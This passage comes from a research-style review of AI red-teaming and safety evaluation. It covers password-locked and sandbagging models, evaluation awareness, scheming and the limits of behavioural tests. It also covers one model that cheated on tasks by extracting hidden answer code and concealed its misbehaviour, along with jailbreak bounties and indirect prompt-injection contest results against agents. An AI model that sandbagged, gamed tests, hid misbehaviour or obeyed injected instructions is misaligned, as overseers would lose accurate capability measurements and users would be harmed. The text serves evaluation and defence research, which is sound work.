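Defenders of automated red-teaming reply that programs aren't restricted to a list of prompts. Perez and colleagues gave their question-writing model only a general instruction and got half a million questions without anyone having to think of them. They usually needed only a few minutes to write an instruction for a new type of harm. A language model can also suggest what to test. AdaTest++ includes a ready-made prompt that asks which kinds of test a subject needs, and one expert used the tool to ask for controversial topics from Reddit. A model trained on text from all over the world might suggest dangers that a small team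 in California would miss.

This reply is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it properly. Gaikwad proposes testing whether an automated attacker that starts from an English-language list finds harms specific to, say, rural India as often as evaluators from there do. If it does, the third step of the argument is wrong. Perez and colleagues themselves caution that a biased question-writer will favour some topics and groups over others, and that a flawed classifier can miss entire types of failure.

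Another reply is that developers will learn about missing harms after release and add them to the list. Gaikwad agrees that this works to some extent, and notes that an earlier study, from 2023, found a 79% jailbreak rate for GPT-4 in languages other than English. Chouldechova and colleagues would presumably object to reading this as a drop from 79% to 9.3%, because the two studies tested different models in different ways. Developers can also learn only from failures they hear about. The main databases of AI incidents rely largely on English-language news, so they may never record harms to people whose language or location keeps them out of that news. Faster patching would then mostly help users whom the tests already covered.

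Hardly anyone claims that automated red-teaming is enough on its own. Perez and colleagues said at the start that their method would not find every serious oversight, and Dheekonda and colleagues say that no fixed catalogue of attacks can be complete. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) summarises the experience of Microsoft's red team as showing that automation widens coverage but human oversight remains indispensable.

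If that is the defenders' position, their remaining disagreement with Gaikwad is largely about money. A company that reads "automation beats people" may cut its budget for human testers, and could lose the ones who would have added to the list of harms. Gaikwad would score red-teaming by how efficiently it searches a stated list and how quickly it finds kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. Comparisons between people and programs have so far measured only how well they search a stated list.

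## Experiments on whether testing reveals what a model can do

A tester can look for the right ability and still miss it, perhaps because the prompt was clumsy or the model lacked a tool it needed. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get from a model and what it could do with better prompting, better tools, more computing time or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). GPT-4 Turbo's gap on buffer overflow tests was 95 percentage points. Testers rarely know how large the gap is, because they have measured only the lower score.

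It can also be hard to tell whether a tester has brought out an ability or supplied it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, propose that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt asking the model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. The capability is hidden if such a prompt exists but the testers don't know it. Researchers know of only a few natural cases of hidden capabilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues created their own.

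### Models with a planted ability

Their method has four steps:

1. Train a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password.
2. In the same training, teach it to answer like a much weaker model when the password is missing.
3. Try to get the good answers back without the password.
4. Compare the result with the model's score when it does get the password.

Since the researchers know how well the model can really do, they can calculate how much of the hidden ability a technique recovers:

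recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked, 80% with the password and 74% after elicitation, the recovery is 90%.

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

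Poor demonstrations worked less well. Locked models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that model but often stayed far below their password scores, however many answers they trained on. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which a tester can use when good answers are easy to recognise but hard to write. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers for the training to reward.

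This is a problem for the most worrying abilities, because nobody can write good demonstrations for a model that is better than any available expert. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers had to work out which models had a hidden ability, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues knew that all of theirs did. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by performing below it on a test. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and trained some of the five to have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours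 to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity.

The testers classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small model the testers used as their trusted comparison, padded to look larger. They expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

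The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. After training on one correct demonstration of a task, Cedar did even better than with its password, and the testers changed their verdict. They ended up judging two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to try this training on the hacking task where the other sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. A later check showed that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain was probably new learning. Training also improved some of the honest models, one by 10 points on difficult science questions.

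Training therefore works better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since the model's highest score matters more than the reason for a lower one. Taylor and colleagues recommend training as a short-term precaution. Their experiment had only one team of testers and a handful of models, and its rules encouraged the testers to exaggerate their confidence, so the results don't give a reliable detection rate.

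A newer method edits the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's activations when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find the direction, v, along which they differ. They then change the activations, h, like this:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t × v

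The term h·v is the model's current position along the direction, and t is its position when it answers honestly. The edit replaces the first with the second and leaves everything else in h alone. In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. (Above 100%, the edited model did slightly better than the model with its password.)

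Hofstätter and others had earlier concluded that this general approach didn't work. Le and colleagues think it failed because the lock behaves like a switch. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activations about 60% of the way to the honest position, so a smaller edit would not have worked.

The recovery rates are impressive, but Le and colleagues had an advantage over the testers in Taylor's experiment. To find v and t, they needed activations from the same model in both states, and they used the password to get the honest ones from password-locked models. Testers with an unfamiliar model would need another source of honest answers, as well as access to the model's internals. The method failed on one other kind of lock, and it recovered only 44% of the hidden ability in one of three models that Hofstätter and others had released.

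Planted abilities are probably easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. They also point out that fine-tuning a model doesn't show what it could do with better tools.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier findings that leading models can behave differently during evaluations. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment. Le and colleagues trained a small model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt indicated an evaluation. The model got 85% of questions right without such a cue and 4% with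 one, even when the cue used wording it had not seen in training. Editing the model's activations recovered about 99% of the lost accuracy.

Evaluation awareness makes a test that finds no failure weaker evidence of safety. In Kaur's example, a failed expert campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, so someone who began with even odds would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. If the dangerous model recognises half of such campaigns and behaves well throughout them, the campaign's chance of success against it falls from 90% to 45% and the likelihood ratio rises to 0.61. The same person should then put the chance of danger at 38%, but testers who didn't know about the awareness would still report 10%.

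METR faced a version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional evaluation before release can't determine whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

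The worry is greatest for scheming, in which a badly misaligned model tries to subvert its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* examines a plan in which the developer searches hard for inputs that make a model do something very bad, and releases it if the worst results don't suggest scheming.

The argument uses Bayes factors, which here are inverted likelihood ratios, so a larger factor is more reassuring. Redwood Research considers a developer who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming and wants only about a 1% chance of releasing a schemer, which requires a Bayes factor of about 20. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time provides a factor of only 9, which would lower the chance of scheming to 2.7%. The essay estimates that behavioural red-teaming might provide a factor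 of 2, which would lower it to 11%.

Red-teaming might miss a scheming model or wrongly implicate an honest one. Models make strange mistakes, so a tester who finds an obvious security hole in code a model wrote may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. Searching harder doesn't necessarily help, because a sufficiently aggressive search will probably find inputs that make any current model behave badly. The developer would need to know how badly an honest version of the same model would behave, but has no such version to test. Outsiders would find the evidence even harder to judge, since it depends on many subjective decisions by people who may want to release the model.

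Redwood Research still considers behavioural red-teaming a useful part of a larger plan. A careless scheming model might fall for a simple trap, which would give the developer very strong evidence of scheming. The essay recommends that a responsible developer in a hurry put three times as much effort into other techniques for controlling AI as into behavioural red-teaming.

The essay bases its factor of 2 on judgement rather than measurement, and assumes only a few years of gradual progress in the methods. Taylor's experiment comes closest to measuring the factor. In its first round, the testers cleared one of the two sandbaggers and none of the three honest models, so the testing was worse than useless. Five models are far too few to estimate a Bayes factor, and a team of experts had built them to be confusing. But the result fits Redwood Research's claim that honest models can look guilty.

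### Tests that run out of range

A model can be too capable for a test to measure, even when it performs as well as it can. The clearest case is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives the model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one six times. It then fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

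Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't to locate the 50% crossing. METR has few hard tasks, even after it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In March it noted that none took more than 30 hours and calculated that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

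GPT-5.6 Sol created another difficulty. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same standard set-up. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
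| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. Its independent test couldn't reliably measure abilities at the model's level, so METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

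Cybersecurity tests have a similar problem. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Slater's team had dismissed those benchmarks as "totally saturated" by late 2025. Slater has a reason to criticize them because he sells an alternative, but Stanford's 2026 AI Index also warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

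A saturated test still gives a lower bound on a model's capability, but it can't distinguish the model from a successor that is twice as good. This matters for companies that add safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. If the threshold is above the hardest task in the test, they can't determine from any score whether the model has reached it.

Testers can write harder tasks. By November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR had added much longer and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Open-ended tasks leave models plenty of room to improve, but people have to judge the results, which is slower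 than an automatic check and allows more disagreement.

High scores can also make a model seem more capable than it is in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and has found that performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

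### Whether a harmful output helps anyone do harm

Red-teaming can similarly exaggerate danger, because an alarming answer may be of little practical use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as the harmful text appears. Testers rarely check whether a user could act on the text, or could have done just as well with a search engine. The paper proposes measuring harmful capability uplift, the ability to cause harm that a model gives a person beyond what ordinary tools already provide.

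Their experiment has at least three conditions:

1. People attempt a task with web search and other ordinary tools, but no AI.
2. The AI attempts the task alone.
3. People attempt the task with the AI.

The uplift ratio, U, is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 15% succeed with it, U is 3. Testing the AI on its own shows whether the novices added anything. If it also succeeds 15% of the time, they may have been passing on its work.

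U is easy to understand, but it can rank risks badly. A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has a U of 5, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a U of 2. Among 1,000 would-be attackers, the first model would help 40 more succeed and the second would help 400 more. A regulator would need the success rates as well as the ratio.

The ratio is also unstable when almost nobody succeeds without help. If nobody does, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has given people an entirely new ability. But if none of 20 unaided novices succeeds, their true success rate could be as high as 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three. One success among 20 people with AI would then make U infinite, even though it would be almost no evidence of uplift.

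Vaccaro and colleagues criticise existing uplift studies, including ones by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants or no proper control group. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and suggest a U of 5 as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, detecting a U of 5 would take about 80 participants in each of the two human groups, by a standard sample-size formula, while detecting a doubling would take about 720 in each. A study of 160 people could therefore easily miss a model that doubled the number of successful attackers.

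Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on other, similar tasks. That seems a low standard for a decision about weapons, since it could leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Nobody can directly check whether performance on the safe tasks predicts performance on the dangerous one.

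Human trials can also take months, and new models come out much more often than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from older models to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only for spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This would work badly with saturated benchmarks, because two models with perfect scores would get the same prediction even if one was much more helpful to an attacker.

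Uplift trials also have an elicitation gap, since the volunteers may not know how to get the best from the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend varying the participants' training, the tools around the model and the computing power it uses for each answer. Beginners who gain nothing from an afternoon with a chatbot might still gain a good deal after a month of practice, or from a version fine-tuned for the task.

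## Public red-teaming events and prize contests

A developer that wants more testers than it can hire can open a model to the public, or offer prizes to outsiders who break its safeguards. Supporters expect a crowd to find failures that a small team would miss. Unlike most private tests, contests can also show how many people tried, how long they spent and how many succeeded.

### The DEF CON challenge

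In August 2023, 2,244 people spent two and a half days attacking eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Austin Carson, one of the organisers, explained the reasoning to KQED, a San Francisco radio station: people with different backgrounds think and phrase things differently, so they may use a model in ways that its makers wouldn't.

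Participants chose from 21 tasks on a game board. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that these ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting false information about citizens' rights. The average participant exchanged 73 messages with the models, which means typing about 37 prompts. When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. They submitted 6,384 conversations, and the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

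The 42% figure covers only the conversations people submitted, which were those they thought had worked, so it is not an attack success rate. About 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission, or roughly one accepted submission for every 30 prompts.

Participants did best at making the models say false things. ITPro Today reports that graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for legal misinformation, but that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. The organisers' later report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A participant who spoke with authority about a topic could get a model to agree with something false, and an innocent user could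 do the same by accident. A team that only imitates criminals might easily overlook these accidental failures.

It is less clear that the crowd found unexpected kinds of failure. The task list already included wrong sums and invented places before the event opened. Participants also divided their effort unevenly, with 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 414 about harmful behaviour that appears in other languages and not in English. The language task got about 2% of the conversations, although it probably made the most use of participants' different backgrounds.

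Readers can't tell from the results which company's model was safest. The dataset doesn't identify the company behind each answer, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. The organisers thought data on this scale was useful for finding systemic harms rather than unlikely ones.

Writing a week after the event in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) considered it a success at opening red-teaming to amateurs but doubted that the data would help anyone hold AI companies to account. (Blili-Hamelin belonged to one of the event's partner organisations.) Even the experts there disagreed about what AI red-teaming included, and some said in the closing discussion that the exercise shouldn't be called red-teaming.

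Their main objection concerned the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the event was meant to support. They argued that red-teaming can help with only the first of its five principles, safe and effective systems. The organisers had linked their tasks to four of the five, including privacy and protection from discrimination. Both positions can be right, because a tester can show that a chatbot leaks private data, but only a law or a company policy can give the affected person a remedy.

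### Who takes part and what happens to the findings

Singh and Blili-Hamelin later studied public red-teaming in more depth with colleagues at Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that had helped host the DEF CON event. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), they interviewed 26 people and observed three public efforts. One was the DEF CON challenge, whose participants included community college students. The others were the AI Democracy Projects, which involved local election officials, and Hack the Future Greenwood, which involved local community organisations.

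The researchers found that members of the public can test systems that companies have already built, but can't shape those still in development. A participant can report that a chatbot gives bad voting advice, for example, but isn't asked whether it should answer questions about voting at all. The researchers ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". One practitioner helped organise a public competition because she thought a broad range of people should keep defining what safety means. But organisers who set fixed tasks have already decided much of that definition.

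Public events also teach people how these models fail, which the researchers consider a benefit separate from any flaws found. They want companies to respond to the findings in ways that outsiders can check, partly because people will have little reason to keep volunteering if nothing happens. The interviews are good evidence of how practitioners understand the work, but they can't show how often a finding leads to a fix.

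One interviewee said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users". Organisers can at least recruit users whom developers tend to overlook. In late 2024, more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). This directly aimed to fill the gap in languages and local knowledge that Gaikwad describes. But the findings depend heavily on what organisers choose to test. The next Singapore challenge drew over 80 participants from 14 countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), but it tested for leaks of private data, so it could add little to the first challenge's findings on stereotypes.

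### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies such as Google and Facebook were using them for ordinary software by the early 2010s. Anthropic used a bug bounty to test its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that read a user's messages and the model's answers and block anything that looks like help with weapons of mass destruction.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The top reward was $15,000.

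The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and none contained more than five answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. The most successful participant reached six such answers by combining several reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

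However, the classifiers achieved this by blocking many harmless requests. They would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, a rate no company could accept in a real product.

The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a beginner making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. But many attackers would need less help. Someone who already knows seven of the steps needs only three answers, and has a 22% chance of getting them all. The questions also weren't equally well protected. More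 than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest one, but only four included an answer to the hardest.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a model into answering eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the last two days. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another came close to one. By then, all the participants together had spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

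Anthropic's count of 339 participants equals the number who passed the first level, so it seems to leave out anyone who gave up before passing it. The share of all visitors who succeeded was therefore probably lower than four in 339.

The results of the bounty and the public challenge are consistent. Kaur counts a person's whole campaign as one trial, so the bounty provided about 183 trials rather than thousands. By the rule of three, no success in 183 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.6%. Within weeks, the public challenge produced one universal jailbreak among 339 participants, a rate of 0.3%, which is well within that range. The bounty was therefore not proof that universal jailbreaks were out of reach.

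### Comparing safeguards by the effort to break them

Anthropic later ran bounties on several versions of the classifiers, so the versions can be compared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table counts a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to all eight with at least half of an unprotected model's detail.

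| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found by the bounty | Hours reported by the finders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 27 on average for a universal jailbreak |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 100 for the universal jailbreak |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 33 on average for a high-risk vulnerability |
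| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 30 for the high-risk vulnerability |

The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result is much more relevant to a real product than the original bounty's. Cunningham and colleagues say it was the most robust of the four systems. This may well be true, but the counts are small. If the final version were exactly as easy to break as the earlier design, 198,000 queries would be expected to turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. Treating the discoveries as independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The expected number of universal jailbreaks would be 1.14, and the chance of finding none would be:

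e^(−1.14) ≈ 32%

The bounties also changed in other ways between systems. The classifiers protected different Claude models, and Anthropic altered the questions and payments partway through.

The person who found the final version's one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. The attack took 30 hours for someone who turned out to have the right idea. A criminal group hiring attackers at random would also have to pay for the failed attempts, so its cost would be closer to that of 1,736 hours of work.

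A more serious problem, reported in a footnote, is that the bounty's large group of paid volunteers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers in sequence. A few expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. On this evidence, a contest is a poor substitute for a very good small team, even if it reaches people the team would never have hired.

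### The Gray Swan contests

Anthropic's contests tested one company's defence against one kind of misuse. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, ran a much broader contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models. In each of 44 simulated settings, attackers had to get an agent to break that setting's rules. For example, an agent with access to medical records might be told not to show one patient another's records. The prizes totalled $171,800.

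The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or once in every 29 attempts. The success rate per session was 12.7%. Every model broke every type of targeted rule at least once.

Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when participants placed instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page or an email, compared with 5.7% when they talked to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A developer that tested only the chat window would have badly underestimated the risk.

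Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust. Larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was not much more robust than its far smaller predecessor, GPT-4o. The attack success rate for another OpenAI model, o3, may be too high because the model was added late, when participants already had weeks of practice. Some of the other differences could also come from uneven testing, since participants chose which agents to attack and for how long.

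The researchers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. After a single query, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings. Within 10 to 100 queries, most models broke them in nearly all settings. These figures show how easily someone can reuse a working attack, but they reveal little about the difficulty of inventing the attacks, which nearly 2,000 people spent a month developing. Criminals share their tools, though, so ease of reuse may matter most to a company whose agent already handles customers' money.

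On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a competition in which entrants hide instructions where AI agents will find them. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are funding the $300,000 in prizes, and that the contest has new scenarios each week until 2 November.

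Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, contestants often broke Chinese companies' open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants usually broke them within about a day. He says developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Gray Swan earns money from those developers, so his claim isn't independent evidence. However, Anthropic's later bounties do suggest that its safeguards against one kind of misuse have become hard to break.

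The contestants have changed as well. The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. If the next contest records fewer successes, the models may be safer, or the people who could have broken them may have stopped entering.

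### What contests can and cannot measure

Contests probably give the best public estimates of how much effort it takes to break a safeguard, because the attackers have a reason to succeed and many of them start independently. Anthropic's earlier design also serves as a rough version of Kaur's positive control. Participants in the same programme found four universal jailbreaks for it, so lack of skill alone can't explain their failure against a later system. Few, if any, private tests seem to have published results that support this kind of reasoning as well.

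Contest conditions can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in real use. Anthropic points out that its public challenge told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and blocked new attacks. A real attacker, however, has no deadline. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were paid for answers with half the usual detail, and might have found more powerful attacks with a stronger incentive.

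Contestants volunteer, and organisers then select from the volunteers. Anthropic selected people for its bounty partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but excludes some of the people it most needs to worry about. Payouts averaged about $20 per estimated hour of work. A foreign intelligence service would spend far more, and somebody who already had a valuable jailbreak might prefer to keep it rather than submit it.

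Prizes also direct participants towards the goals the sponsor has named. Anthropic's bounty, for example, paid nothing for finding that the model gave dangerous medical advice. Contests occasionally reveal other flaws anyway. One bounty report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had exposed a mistake in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful. Anthropic hadn't been looking for this flaw and learned of it only because it helped someone reach the goal Anthropic had set.

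Organisers can make the goal more open. At the next DEF CON challenge, participants had to find flaws that the model's documentation didn't mention, as the winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This rewards people for noticing what the developer left out, but the results are harder to measure than in other contests because each flaw is different and judges have to decide whether it matters.

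Even an open contest mostly tests safeguards. Fredrikson says that every model on Gray Swan's public platform has its safeguards switched on, and that models without them are sometimes available, but only to vetted people who sign confidentiality agreements. A month without a successful attack would therefore be evidence that the safeguards are strong rather than that the underlying model is harmless.

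## What testers say about time, access and working conditions

The Gray Swan contestants had about a month to develop their attacks. Professional testers often have less time to examine a model before its release, which is one reason critics say testing lags behind releases. Testing can also lag because nobody has a test hard enough for the model's abilities, and extra time won't fix that.

### How long testers get before a release

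In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

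OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, rather than the version it released. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released version.

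Testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A week of testing might have missed them, although testers today might find them faster because they probably have more ready-made tests than testers had in 2022. These articles draw on the same newspaper report, so they don't confirm one another, and the testers they quote are anonymous.

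System cards and testers' reports provide a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows that developers and testers had disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, and miclchen checked only some of it. The table also includes the six months for GPT-4 and a later figure from METR (2026), which had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. Of the other testers, Apollo Research is an independent evaluator, CAISI is the US government's testing centre, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

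| Release | Model | Reported window | Who says so | Developer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI GPT-4 | Six months | Financial Times | Began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 |
| February 2024 | Google Gemini 1.5 Pro | "A number of weeks" for outside groups | Google | – |
| May 2024 | OpenAI GPT-4o | About ten weeks for outside red-teamers | Inferred from OpenAI's dates | Testers used versions from different stages of training |
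| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview and o1-mini | METR: 6 and 12 days | The tester | – |
| February 2025 | Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR: about a week | The tester | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | METR: 7 days with an earlier version | OpenAI | Called its own safety tests "extensive" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | METR: three weeks; others: days | The tester; Financial Times | Good balance of speed and thoroughness |
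| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | METR: three weeks | The tester | Microsoft's red team also spent several weeks on it |
| September 2025 | Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo: under a week | Researchers citing the system card | "Fairly short notice" |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR: two weeks | The tester | – |
| November 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute: 8 days; CAISI: a week | Anthropic | – |
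| February 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute: 3 working days; CAISI: a week | Anthropic | – |
| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | SecureBio: 8 days | OpenAI | Other outside testers confirmed the final safeguards |
| September 2026 | Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | METR: ten business days | The tester | – |

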